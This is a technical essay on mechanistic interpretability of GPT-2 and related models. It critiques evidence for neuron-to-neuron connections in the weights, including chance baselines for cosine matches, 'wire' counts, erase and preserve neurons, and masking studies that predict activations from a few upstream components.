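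The best individual example is neuron 2537 in layer 1. Its input vector has a cosine of 0.91 with a sum that represents the *non*-activation of two layer 0 neurons, 2977 and 1993. In the table's notation, the input vector is close to −**w**_A − **w**_B, so either upstream neuron lowers the pre-activation when it fires. When neither fires, they contribute nothing, so whatever activates neuron 2537 must come from its bias or the rest of the stream.

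Chance can't explain this match. Two vectors define a plane, and the probability that a random plane in 768 dimensions would lie this close to a given vector is below 10⁻²⁹⁰. It remains negligible even after allowing for the billion or so pairs the search could have chosen.

### How much a cosine of 0.3 explains

The square of the cosine gives the share of the input vector's squared length that lies along the sum. This share is 83% for neuron 2537, and a cosine of 0.5 would give 25%. A typical successful match in the middle layers has a cosine of 0.3, so 9% of the squared length lies along the sum and 91% lies in other directions.

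The neuron's behaviour also depends on what is in the stream, so the sum doesn't necessarily explain 9% of it. A sum with a cosine of 0.3 could still predict the neuron well if upstream components rarely add anything along the part of the input weights that the sum misses. If they often do, even a cosine of 0.91 could leave out much of what activates the neuron. A later study by Knittel and Pfister avoids this problem by predicting activations instead of weights, and compares its chosen inputs with randomly selected ones.

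Knittel and colleagues cautiously describe a resemblance between transformers and vector symbolic architectures, and say their experiments indicate mechanisms "similar to" bundling and binding. They also say these principles help explain a significant portion of the weights. This is fair for the first layer but harder to defend for the middle layers, where at least half of the neurons have a cosine below 0.3.

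### Whether chance could produce the matches

A search through enough candidates will find some that fit by chance. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) took genetic data from 90 people and used a standard method to select 25 of 47,292 measurements. Those 25 predicted the activity of a particular gene with a correlation of 0.92. They point out that this correlation means little unless we know how well the best 25 of 47,292 *unrelated* measurements would do. The same question applies to the search in GPT-2, which has about as many candidates.

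One can estimate the answer for an idealised case with 50,000 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions and an arbitrary target vector. Most of the random vectors have cosines with the target close to zero, but the best has a cosine of about 0.15, and the best five average 0.14. When these five are added, their overlaps with the target add up to 0.7. Their components perpendicular to the target point in different directions and partly cancel, so the sum has a length of only 2.3. Its cosine with the target is therefore 0.7 / 2.3, or 0.30.

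| Random vectors in the sum | Cosine with the target | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 40 | 0.62 | 38% |

Fan and colleagues derive a formula for the best few of many unrelated candidates. For four or five vectors, it gives a cosine of about 0.3, which agrees with the second row. The similarity cut-offs would not prevent random vectors from reaching this value, because about 4,000 of the 50,000 have a cosine above 0.05 with the target, and about 140 are above 0.1.

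Nor does forbidding weights rule it out. Engineers have even built a method of data compression on the fact that sums of random vectors can approximate almost anything. Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda (2012), in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression*, fix the coefficients of the sum in advance, so the only freedom lies in which vectors to add. At each step, their algorithm picks the vector that best matches what remains of the target. With M random vectors to choose from in n dimensions, each step removes a fraction of about 2 ln(M)/n of the remaining squared length. For 50,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, that is nearly 3% per step, whatever the target. (The approximation is slightly generous at this size.)

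A cosine of 0.3 from a sum of up to 40 vectors is therefore not enough to show a bundle. But the table doesn't give the chance level for GPT-2. If it did, sums of 40 vectors would reach 0.62 with any target, and most middle-layer neurons would score below chance. GPT-2's embeddings and output vectors differ in length, and many of them may point in similar directions. If 40 candidates share a component unrelated to the target, that component adds up instead of cancelling, which lowers the cosine. The real chance level could be well below the values in the table, and possibly below 0.3.

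The individual members of a large bundle are also hard to verify. In a real bundle of 40, each member would have a cosine of about 0.16 with the input vector, but the most similar of 50,000 random vectors reaches 0.15. Ranking by similarity would therefore mix real members with vectors that are similar by chance.

### Controls that would settle the question

Knittel and colleagues don't report a control for chance matches, but one would be easy to run. It would replace each neuron's input vector with a random one and keep GPT-2's real candidates, the cut-offs and the limit on the size of the sum. If 40% of real neurons in a layer reached 0.3 and only 5% of random vectors did, most of the matches would be genuine, whereas a random rate of 38% would mean that chance could account for nearly all of them. The random vectors should also favour the same directions as the layer's real input vectors,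 because otherwise a difference might only show that neurons tend to read from the parts of the stream where most output vectors lie.

Even if earlier neurons' output vectors rebuilt a neuron's input weights better than random vectors did, that would not show that the earlier neurons send it anything. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) compares the output vectors of GPT-2 Medium's neurons with the input vectors of neurons in every layer, including earlier ones. Kearney expected the best matches to be in the next few layers, but for most layers he found them within the same layer. Neurons in the same layer cannot affect each other, because they all compute their activations before any of them adds to the stream. Many of these matches are between a neuron's output vector and its own input vector. These neurons include the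 erasing neurons that Elhage and colleagues suspected, and others that Kearney thinks preserve information by adding to the direction they read.

His comparison suggests a stricter control, repeating the search with the same number of output vectors from *later* layers. These can't influence the neuron at the same token, so any success must come from directions that neurons throughout the model share. If the sums describe communication, earlier outputs should give clearly better matches than later ones. A third option is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of GPT-2. Wang finds that couplings in untrained models are at chance level, so this would show how much of the result requires training.

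All of these controls compare weights, so they can't replace an intervention. Knittel and colleagues carry one out for neuron 1321 in layer 7, using an ablation to check its connection with the word "to". This is stronger evidence about a single neuron than a cosine of 0.3. To support the general claim, one would have to repeat the test on a random sample of middle-layer neurons. For each neuron, one would silence the members of its sum and then, for comparison, an equal number of similarly active components outside the sum.

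## Counting aligned neuron pairs across the whole model

One can also look for direct connections across all of GPT-2 by comparing every neuron's output vector with the input vectors of all later neurons and counting the close matches.

OpenAI released data of this kind in 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of what activates the neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 of them. With the descriptions they published lists of the upstream and downstream neurons that have the most positive and most negative connections to each neuron. The project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability* reproduces, defines the strength of a connection as

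**w** · (**g** ⊙ **r**)

where **w** is the upstream neuron's output vector, **r** the downstream neuron's input vector and **g** the scales of the LayerNorm between them. This is the virtual weight without the centring step, so it includes some overlap that LayerNorm removes whenever **w** and **g** ⊙ **r** both have nonzero means. (The team later found that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of GELU. This changed the published activations a little but not these lists, which use only weights.)

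Like the search for sums, these lists need a chance level for comparison. A neuron halfway through GPT-2 XL has more than 150,000 upstream neurons, and the best match among that many random directions would have a cosine of about 0.11. In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Wang calculates the chance level for GPT-2 small and counts the pairs that exceed it.

### The coupling coefficient

Wang uses one formula for neurons, attention heads and embedding tables. If a component writes to the stream through a matrix W and another reads from it through a matrix R, their coupling coefficient is

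C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a neuron, R is a single row, the folded input vector **r′**, and W is a single column, the output vector **w**. Their product is one number, whose norm is its absolute value, so

C = |**r′** · **w**| / (‖**r′**‖ ‖**w**‖) = |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. For the pair of neurons in the earlier four-dimensional example, C is 0.71.

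Heads and embedding tables use many directions at once. For them, C² is a weighted average of squared cosines between the writer's directions and the reader's, with the most weight on the directions that each uses most strongly. For a neuron that reads from the token embedding table, the average runs over the vocabulary:

C² = Σ (**r̂** · **e**ₜ)² / Σ ‖**e**ₜ‖²

Here **r̂** is the neuron's input vector scaled to length one, **e**ₜ is the embedding of token t, and both sums run over all tokens.

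C² has the same chance average, exactly 1/768, for every kind of component in GPT-2 small. For two neurons, we can show this by fixing the input vector and letting the output vector point in any direction with equal probability. We choose 768 perpendicular axes, one of them along the input vector. The squared cosines between the output vector and these axes always add up to one, and they all have the same average, so each averages 1/768. The cosine itself averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√768, the 0.036 given earlier.

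### Expected and observed counts

GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers, which form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. Each of these contains 3,072 × 3,072 pairs of neurons, so the total is

66 × 3,072² = 622,854,144

Neuron pairs make up 98% of the connections that Wang scores. For each pair of layers, his program multiplies the output vectors of one by the input vectors of the other, records the counts and discards the cosines, so it never has to hold all 623 million cosines in memory.

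The squared cosine between two random directions follows a Beta(1/2, 767/2) distribution, which gives the probability that a pair exceeds any threshold. The probability of a cosine above 0.2 or below −0.2, about 5.5 standard deviations from zero, is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying this by the number of pairs gives an expected count of 13.8 such pairs.

| Cosine beyond ± | Expected by chance | Observed in GPT-2 small | Observed frequency |
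|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 0.20 | 13.8 | 140,927 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 | 1 in 7,900 |
| 0.30 | 10⁻⁸ | 26,100 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.50 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2,066 | 1 in 300,000 |

The largest cosine among 623 million random pairs would typically be 0.217, whereas the largest in GPT-2 small is 0.89. Wang uses the term "wires" for the 2,066 pairs at or beyond 0.5. GPT-2's initial weights were random, so training must have produced the excess alignment.

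Most neuron pairs show no sign of alignment beyond chance. The spread of their cosines is within 3% of that for random directions, and the counts in Wang's chart follow the chance curve except at the extremes. The angle between the two vectors therefore gives no evidence of a connection for a typical pair of neurons in GPT-2.

Wang repeats the count in six other models. The last column below divides the number of neurons in each by its number of wires.

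| Model | Neuron pairs | Wires | Neurons per wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 623 million | 2,066 | 18 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.6 billion | 3,124 | 31 |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.5 billion | 6,001 | 31 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 623 million | 376 | 98 |
| Pythia-160m | 623 million | 725 | 51 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 52 billion | 2,389 | 137 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 133 billion | 1,837 | 285 |

All seven models have far more wires than chance would produce, so the basic finding is not limited to GPT-2. The number varies widely, though. GPT-2 small has more than five times as many wires as GPT-Neo-125M, even though these two models and Pythia-160m have the same number of layers, neurons and stream dimensions. Some aspect of the training or the remaining design differences must explain the gap, but the counts don't show which.

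Pythia-6.9B has over 200 times as many neuron pairs as GPT-2 small but fewer wires. This may be partly because 0.5 is a stricter threshold in a wider stream. It is 14 standard deviations from zero in GPT-2 small and 32 in Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 stream dimensions. Even so, strong one-to-one alignment seems to be more common in GPT-2 small than in larger models, so it is risky to assume that their neurons are wired to the same extent.

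### Connections or shared directions

Wang concludes from the excess that neurons are "directly wired to each other". His calculation rules out random directions, which few people would expect in a trained model anyway. Many neurons may point towards a few common directions, in which case a high cosine between two of them need not reflect anything specific to that pair.

Suppose that 300 neurons in early layers have output vectors with a cosine of 0.5 to some direction **u**, and that 300 neurons in late layers have input vectors with the same cosine to **u**. If the vectors are otherwise random, each of these output vectors has a cosine of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each of these input vectors. The two groups would form 90,000 pairs, nearly all with a cosine above 0.2. That is more than half the number of pairs observed above 0.2, but only 0.014% of all pairs, so they would hardly affect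 the overall spread. The close match between that spread and the chance level therefore doesn't rule out such groups.

Weak common directions can't explain the wires, because two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 to **u** rarely have a cosine of 0.5 to each other. But a small group of neurons with a strong common direction could produce about as many wires. If 46 output vectors and 45 later input vectors all had a cosine of 0.8 with **u**, all 2,070 output-input pairs would have a cosine of about 0.64. So the 2,066 wires could be separate connections, or they could be one signal that a few dozen neurons write and a few dozen others read. Both would be real structure in the weights, but their graphs would be very different.

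We can expect the input vectors of neurons in the same layer to share some directions, because LayerNorm multiplies them all by the same 768 scales, which gives some coordinates more influence on every neuron. One could check how much this matters by removing the few directions that a layer's input vectors share most and counting again.

Nearly half of the possible connections between attention heads exceed the random-direction baseline by two standard deviations, so when Wang chooses which ones to draw, he instead compares each with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. For neurons, he reports the counts against random directions and selects no individual connections.

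Shared directions also complicate Wang's finding that neurons couple more strongly to the token embedding in later layers. The stronger coupling doesn't necessarily mean that late neurons depend more on the token at their position, because GPT-2 uses the same table to embed input tokens and to predict the next token. The OpenAI documentation uses this table in its formulas for both the tokens that activate a neuron and the tokens that a neuron promotes. Suppose the current token is "to" and upstream components have already added the direction for "Alice" as a prediction of the next token. A late neuron that reads this direction is responding to the prediction rather than to the current token.

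The coupling alone can't separate these two explanations. Comparing it with the Pythia models, which have separate tables for input and output, would help. Wang also warns that his chance level for embedding tables is too lenient when the table's vectors favour some directions, so he treats these results as effect sizes and doesn't use them to select individual connections.

### Neurons that read and write the same direction

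Wang counts only pairs of neurons in different layers, so his totals exclude matches between a neuron's output vector and its own input vector. In a 2023 master's thesis at MIT, Kearney reports such matches in GPT-2 Medium and in GPT-J, a larger open model.

Kearney calls a neuron an erase neuron if its output vector points nearly opposite to its input vector, and a preserve neuron if the two point the same way. What such a neuron does to the stream depends on more than the angle. Let V = **r′** · **w** be the dot product of its own two vectors, and suppose that its bias is zero and its pre-activation a is large, so that GELU(a) is almost equal to a. Before the neuron fires, the stream's dot product with **r′** is aZ, where Z is the number LayerNorm divides by. The neuron adds a**w**, which changes this dot product by aV. The result is

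aZ + aV = aZ (1 + V/Z)

If V = −Z, the neuron removes all of the component. If V = −0.1Z, it removes a tenth, and if V = −2Z, it reverses the component's sign. The cosine could be −1 in all three cases. Because of GELU, the neuron also adds almost nothing when the dot product is very negative, so removing a component that can take either sign would require two neurons with opposite input vectors.

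Kearney proposes that the stream has limited room, so the model must remove information it no longer needs, and erase neurons would do this. Preserve neurons would instead strengthen a direction so that overlapping contributions from other neurons don't obscure it.

He tested this on a few neurons of each kind in layer 1 of GPT-2 Medium, the layer that seemed to have the largest share of them. Using text from the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English, he measured the stream along each neuron's input vector before the MLP layer and again after adding the neuron's own output. Erase neurons narrowed the range of values and moved them closer to zero, and the new values correlated much less with the old ones. Preserve neurons widened the range.

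A single preserve neuron can evidently also dominate its layer's effect on one direction. With the neuron present, the layer's total output along the neuron's input vector correlated strongly with the component already in the residual stream. Without it, the correlation disappeared or became negative, so the rest of the layer did nothing to maintain that component and sometimes counteracted it.

The results for erase neurons are harder to interpret. When Kearney removed one, the layer's total output became much more positively correlated with what was already in the stream. He describes the correlation with the neuron in place as only moderate. If a layer clears a direction, its total output should strongly oppose what is already there. If the output is unrelated to the old component, that component stays in the stream. Some of these neurons may therefore offset what their neighbours add,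 without freeing any space. Kearney also didn't check whether removing them affects later neurons or the model's predictions, so his idea that they manage the stream's memory remains a hypothesis.

Part of his thesis supports the idea that input and output vectors in a layer use the same directions. He tested how well the stream's dot product with a single vector identifies simple properties of a token. After attention in layer 3, for example, the best input vector identified repeated tokens with 94% accuracy and the best output vector with 92%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. The best single coordinate of the stream reached 63%. There are four times as many neurons as coordinates, so a good match by chance is more likely among the neurons, but this is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

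In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) studied the same alignment in 12 newer models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They call a neuron that detects a direction an "enrichment neuron" if it adds to that direction and a "depletion neuron" if it subtracts from it. In every model, the median cosine between a neuron's input and output vectors is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

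These models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Using Swish, a function similar to GELU, a typical gated neuron computes

activation = Swish(**r**₁ · LayerNorm(**x**)) × (**r**₂ · LayerNorm(**x**))

The second factor can be negative, so the neuron can either add or subtract its output vector, unlike GPT-2's one-sided neurons. A neuron whose output vector is opposite to **r**₂ and perpendicular to **r**₁ shrinks the component along **r**₂, whether positive or negative, when the direction **r**₁ is present. Gerstner and Schütze call this conditional depletion, one of six classes in their scheme. Another class contains neurons whose output vector is nearly perpendicular to both input vectors.

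They suggest that enrichment neurons add related information to a concept, as an early step in recalling facts, and that depletion neurons clean up the residual stream before the final prediction. This fits their threshold better than the idea that enrichment neurons simply amplify their input, because they count a cosine of 0.5 as alignment, at which only 25% of the output vector's squared length lies along the input vector. A neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could qualify, because related concepts may have similar directions.

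It is unclear whether GPT-2 follows the same pattern. Kearney found both kinds of neuron in an early layer of GPT-2 Medium, but his thesis does not describe a shift from one to the other with depth. According to Gerstner and Schütze, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calculated the input-output cosines for GPT-2 but did not interpret them. That study mainly tested whether the same neurons appear when GPT-2 is retrained from a different random start. Between 1% and 5% of neurons did, judged by whether they consistently activated on the same inputs.

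### Why aligned neurons fire together

Wang concludes that the wires are in use, because the activations of the two neurons in each pair tend to be correlated on ordinary text. The median absolute correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. A correlation of 0.31 means that one neuron's activation accounts for about 10% of the variance in the other's.

This large difference rules out the possibility that most wires join neurons that hardly ever fire. It doesn't show that the upstream neuron causes the downstream one to fire, because preserve neurons would produce the same pattern without any causal effect. Suppose an upstream neuron A has input and output vectors with a cosine of 0.9, and a later neuron B has an input vector with a cosine of 0.9 with A's input vector. A and B tend to fire together because their input vectors are similar. They also form a wire, because a cosine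 of 0.9 is an angle of 26 degrees, so A's output vector is at most 52 degrees from B's input vector and their cosine is at least 0.62.

A and B also respond to almost the same direction in the stream. If an early attention head writes that direction, both will fire, and B would fire even if A's output were zero. Their correlation would then come from the head. A could even contribute very little to B's pre-activation, if A's output vector is short.

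A fairer comparison would use pairs of neurons whose input vectors are just as similar but where the upstream output vector is not aligned with the downstream input vector. If wires still had a clearly higher correlation, common input would not fully explain it. The signs would provide another check, since a positive cosine should make the downstream neuron more active and a negative one less active, but Wang's figures use absolute values for both the cosine and the correlation.

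### Possible connections and actual use

Wang says that his map shows which connections the weights permit, not which ones the model uses on a given input. A connection may go unused because the upstream neuron is inactive, or because its effect is too small to lift the downstream neuron's pre-activation out of the range where GELU is almost flat. Some large virtual weights are also side effects of superposition, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows.

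But weak connections can together outweigh a strong one, as in the earlier example with 1,000 unrelated neurons. Suppose all neurons have vectors of the same length and their activations vary independently and by equal amounts. A connection's share of the downstream neuron's variation is then proportional to its squared cosine. A neuron in the last block has 33,792 upstream neurons, and at the chance average of 1/768 their squared cosines add up to 44. A single wire with a cosine of 0.5 adds 0.25, which is less than 1% of the total. For the whole model, the counts in the first table imply that the 140,927 pairs above 0.2 account for about 1% to 2% of the sum of all squared cosines.

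These proportions change if few neurons are active at once. If the neuron at the other end of the wire fires on a token where only 1% of the other neurons fire, the background sum drops to 0.44 and the wire's share rises to over a third. How often this happens depends on the activations, which the count does not include.

Wang's evidence that the map identifies components the model needs comes mostly from attention heads. His one experiment on neurons tests connections from neurons to heads in induction, where the model copies a continuation that appeared earlier in the text.

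Wang gave GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. The model can't predict the random tokens the first time, so its average loss on the first half is about 12.6. On the second half it can copy, and its loss falls to about 0.2. He calls this difference in loss the induction gain. He ranked neurons by their total squared coupling to the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour, then replaced the activations of the top neurons with their averages. For comparison, he did the same to random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

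| Model | Neurons ablated | Induction gain lost | Median for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 300 | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 1,000 | 37.1% | 5.1% |

The weights helped to find neurons that matter for induction in GPT-2 small. Ablating the selected neurons removed 19.5% of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.11, while none of the five random sets of 1,000 neurons removed more than 0.9% of the gain. The result for Pythia-160m is less specific to induction, because ablating the selected neurons raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42, compared with 0.09 for the random sets.

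Even in GPT-2, the experiment doesn't establish that these neurons act through the connections used to select them. Mean ablation measures a total effect, so the neurons may have influenced induction through other components. The random sets also differ from the selected neurons in ways besides their coupling to the five heads. Neurons that couple strongly to those heads may couple strongly to heads in general, or add more to the residual stream. Neurons chosen for their coupling to other heads in the same layers would have made a better control.

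Induction is also an awkward choice for testing neurons. Neurons couple weakly to four of the five heads, which each rank in the bottom three of the twelve heads in their layer, so these four probably take most of their input from other heads. Wang suggests factual recall as a better test because it depends more on MLP layers. His experiment doesn't test the neuron-to-neuron connections, which make up 98% of the map. One could test such a connection directly by removing the upstream neuron's contribution from only the downstream neuron's input and checking whether the downstream neuron's activation changes on ordinary text.

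## Predicting a neuron's activation from a few earlier components

Knittel and Pfister run interventions of this kind on every MLP neuron in all four sizes of GPT-2, but they change thousands of connections at a time instead of one. In their July 2026 study, they investigate whether a small share of the upstream components is enough to predict when a neuron fires. They also account for how much each upstream component varies on real text, which their group's 2024 study did not do.

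In most layers, 5% of the upstream components are enough to predict fairly reliably when a neuron is active. For the last layer of GPT-2 small, 5% is still about 2,150 components.

### Scoring the upstream components

For each target neuron, Knittel and Pfister rank all upstream neurons and attention dimensions. (An attention dimension is one of the 64 coordinates of a head's output before the final matrix, so each attention layer in GPT-2 small has 768 of them.) The score is the variance of a component's direct contribution across tokens:

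score = Var(cV/Z) = V² Var(c/Z)

Suppose one upstream neuron has a virtual weight of 0.5, and its normalised activation, c/Z, has a standard deviation of 0.2. Its score is 0.5² × 0.2² = 0.01. Another neuron has a virtual weight of 0.1, but its normalised activation has a standard deviation of 2, so its score is 0.1² × 2² = 0.04. The second neuron ranks higher, although its virtual weight is a fifth as large, because its normalised activation varies ten times as much.

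The virtual weight is the same for every token, so it can be factored out of the variance. This means one can estimate the variance of each upstream component from sample text and reuse it for many target neurons. The method therefore takes little compute, and it requires no training.

Research on pruning, which shrinks networks by removing parts of them, already used similar scores. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, point out that the average squared error from replacing an activation with its mean is, by definition, the activation's variance. They removed the 20% of MLP neurons with the lowest variance from an image-recognition model and added the neurons' average outputs to a bias. The model kept 99% of its accuracy without retraining.

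*Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the variance of each input to a layer by the sum of the input's squared weights. This is equivalent to adding up the input's scores for all the neurons in that layer, so it gives one ranking for the whole layer. Knittel and Pfister rank the inputs of each neuron separately, so a component can rank high for one neuron and low for another in the same layer.

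The score is only a rough guide to how much masking a component will change the pre-activation, partly because it includes variation that comes from Z. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the upstream neuron had an activation of 1.5 in both versions, so the variance of 0.22 came entirely from Z. Replacing the activation with its average would not have changed the pre-activation.

The score also ignores correlations between components. Suppose one masks 1,000 components whose contributions each have a variance of 0.001. Their total has a variance of 1 if they are independent, but about 11 if every pair has a correlation of 0.01. Two contributions can also cancel each other, in which case keeping only one of them is worse than masking both. Scoring components separately misses these effects, so one has to test the selected set as a whole.

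### Masking the other inputs

For a given share, such as 5%, Knittel and Pfister keep the real activations of the top-ranked components and always keep the token and position embeddings. They replace every other activation c with its average c̄ and recalculate the target neuron's pre-activation:

ã = (1/Z) (Σ cₛVₛ over kept components + Σ c̄ₛVₛ over masked components) + b′

In the example with two upstream neurons, suppose these are the only inputs, Z is 1 and the bias is 0. The first neuron has an average activation of 0.1 and the second an average of 0.5. On the current token their activations are 0.3 and 4, so the real pre-activation is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.55. Keeping only the second, higher-ranked neuron's activation and setting the first to its average gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.45. Keeping only the first neuron's activation and setting the second to its average gives 0.20, which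 is much further from 0.55.

The mask changes only what the target neuron receives directly. A masked neuron in block 2 can still influence the result by activating a neuron in block 10 that the mask keeps. Z also keeps its value from the ordinary run, so it still depends on everything in the stream. The test therefore measures how many direct inputs a neuron needs, but not how small a network could compute its activation, because producing the right values for those inputs might take many more components.

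Using averages instead of zeros also keeps constant contributions in place. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested a small Qwen model on questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from other questions barely changed this preference, because the activations were almost the same for every question. In Knittel and Pfister's test, such neurons would count as unimportant even if the target neuron could not work without them.

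Knittel and Pfister calculate the averages and variances on the training split of MiniPile, a varied, deduplicated text collection, and run the tests on its test split. They also test Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with 490 million parameters and gated neurons. In the layer-by-layer tests, they predict only the nonlinear factor of each gated neuron.

One of the two measures of success is the correlation between a neuron's real and masked pre-activations across tokens, averaged over all neurons in a layer. If all contributions were independent, the square of a neuron's correlation would be the share of the variance in its real pre-activation that comes from the kept components.

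The other is AUROC, which measures how well the masked pre-activation separates active from inactive cases. Knittel and Pfister count a GPT-2 neuron as active if its activation after GELU is above 0.5, which requires a pre-activation above about 0.67. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen active case has a higher masked pre-activation than a randomly chosen inactive one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

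When a neuron is rarely active, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.9 can still produce many false positives. Suppose a neuron is active on 5% of tokens, and its masked pre-activations follow two normal curves of equal width, one for active tokens and one for inactive tokens. At an AUROC of 0.9, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the active tokens would produce about four false positives for every true positive.

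Neither measure is sensitive to scale. If masking halved every deviation from a neuron's average pre-activation, both scores would still be perfect, but the neuron would pass on the wrong values to later layers. Knittel and Pfister also don't specify whether they calculate AUROC for each neuron separately or for all neurons in a layer together. Combining the neurons would make the task easier, because the bias and the average contributions already indicate which neurons are active most often.

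### Results by layer

With 5% of upstream components kept, AUROC is above 0.9 in most layers of the five models. Both measures are consistently high when 10% or more are kept. Results vary more between layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B than in the GPT-2 models, and they are clearly better in its early and late layers than in its middle layers.

The first layer is an exception, because keeping only 1% of the components there does little damage. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer neuron has 768 upstream attention dimensions, so 1% is about eight. Most of the information must come from the embeddings, which the mask always keeps. This agrees with the 2024 study, in which sums of token embeddings matched the input vectors of first-layer neurons well.

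When Knittel and Pfister keep 15% of the components, a disproportionate share usually comes from the layers just before the target neuron. In the GPT-2 models, layers in the upper half provide inputs to a wide range of later layers, while lower layers mostly provide inputs to nearby layers. The first attention layer is hardly selected in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-0.5B. In Qwen, MLP neurons generally rely more on attention layers, especially in the early and middle parts of the model.

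The growth of the residual stream may partly explain the preference for nearby layers. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) found that the stream's length in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the model, and that the outputs of attention and MLP layers grow at a similar rate. At that rate, the outputs become 3.7 times as large over 30 layers. Because the score depends on the square of the contribution, a component from 30 layers earlier would score about 14 times lower than a recent one with the same alignment. In GPT-2 small, the stream's growth accelerates with depth.

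Heimersheim and Turner suggest that the model may use this growth to let old information fade, since writing larger vectors is easier than cancelling old ones exactly. Knittel and Pfister do not test whether growth accounts for their pattern. Ranking components by cosine similarity alone would test this, because it removes the effect of size. If nearby layers still ranked highest, neurons would also be better aligned with recent outputs.

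### Simpler rankings and chance

To see which part of the score matters, Knittel and Pfister repeat the test on the middle layer of each model with simpler rankings. Ranking by the size of the virtual weight alone gives almost the same AUROC as the full score in GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, so in these models one could choose a neuron's inputs nearly as well without running any text through the model. Including the variance helps visibly in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, especially when the mask keeps few components. Knittel and Pfister suggest that activation variances are less evenly spread in these two models.

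This result is compatible with the finding in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that large virtual weights are often useless. A ranking that keeps thousands of inputs can include many useless ones and still succeed, as long as it also includes most of those that matter, so its success is little evidence about whether any individual connection matters.

Ranking by variance alone, which gives every target neuron the same inputs, does much worse than the full score in all five models. Random selection also does badly, with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.86 even when it keeps 25% of the components. Knittel and Pfister conclude that the dependencies are selective and that redundancy alone can't explain the results.

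The comparison with random selection overstates the case, though. The largest contributions to a sum always account for more than their share of its variance, even if the weights are random. Suppose a neuron has thousands of independent inputs with equally variable activations, and its virtual weights follow a normal distribution, as they would if all vectors pointed in random directions. The 5% of inputs with the largest virtual weights then supply 28% of the variance, and the top 25% supply 72%. For a neuron that is active on 5% of tokens, this gives approximately the following AUROC:

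| Share of inputs kept | Inputs chosen at random | Inputs with the largest virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The value for random selection at 25% is in the middle of the range Knittel and Pfister report, so the idealised case is not wildly unrealistic. The idealised case suggests that a neuron with no special wiring could reach about 0.81 when the mask keeps 5% of its inputs. Knittel and Pfister's result of over 0.9 is better, but some of the difference could come from the embeddings, which the mask always keeps, or from unequal activation variances. Wang's finding that most pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small are no better aligned than random directions is another reason for caution.

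*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this reason that researchers should test their methods on networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to photographs in a dead salmon. As with the 2024 search, a more specific control would give each target neuron a random input vector. If 5% of the components predicted these artificial neurons just as well, the sparsity would not be evidence of selective wiring.

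### Masking every neuron at once

In the tests so far, each target neuron receives its kept inputs unchanged from the ordinary run. Knittel and Pfister then mask the inputs of all MLP neurons in all layers at once, so that errors in one layer affect the next. They measure the effect on perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Every neuron has its own mask, so a component masked for one neuron may still be an input to another. The attention heads still read the whole stream.

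Perplexity barely changes when the masks remove the lowest-ranked 25% of connections, but gets noticeably worse when they remove a random 25%. As the masks keep fewer components, perplexity begins to rise faster and approaches the result of ranking by variance alone. Knittel and Pfister take this as the point where choosing inputs for each neuron separately loses its advantage over ordinary pruning. The table gives that point for each model, with the corresponding number of inputs to a neuron in the last layer.

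| Model | Upstream neurons and attention dimensions | Share kept when the advantage fades | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 43,008 | 5–10% | 2,150–4,300 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 118,784 | 5–10% | 5,900–11,900 |
| GPT-2 Large | 225,280 | about 15% | 33,800 |
| GPT-2 XL | 377,600 | about 15% | 56,600 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 133,376 | 15–25% | 20,000–33,300 |

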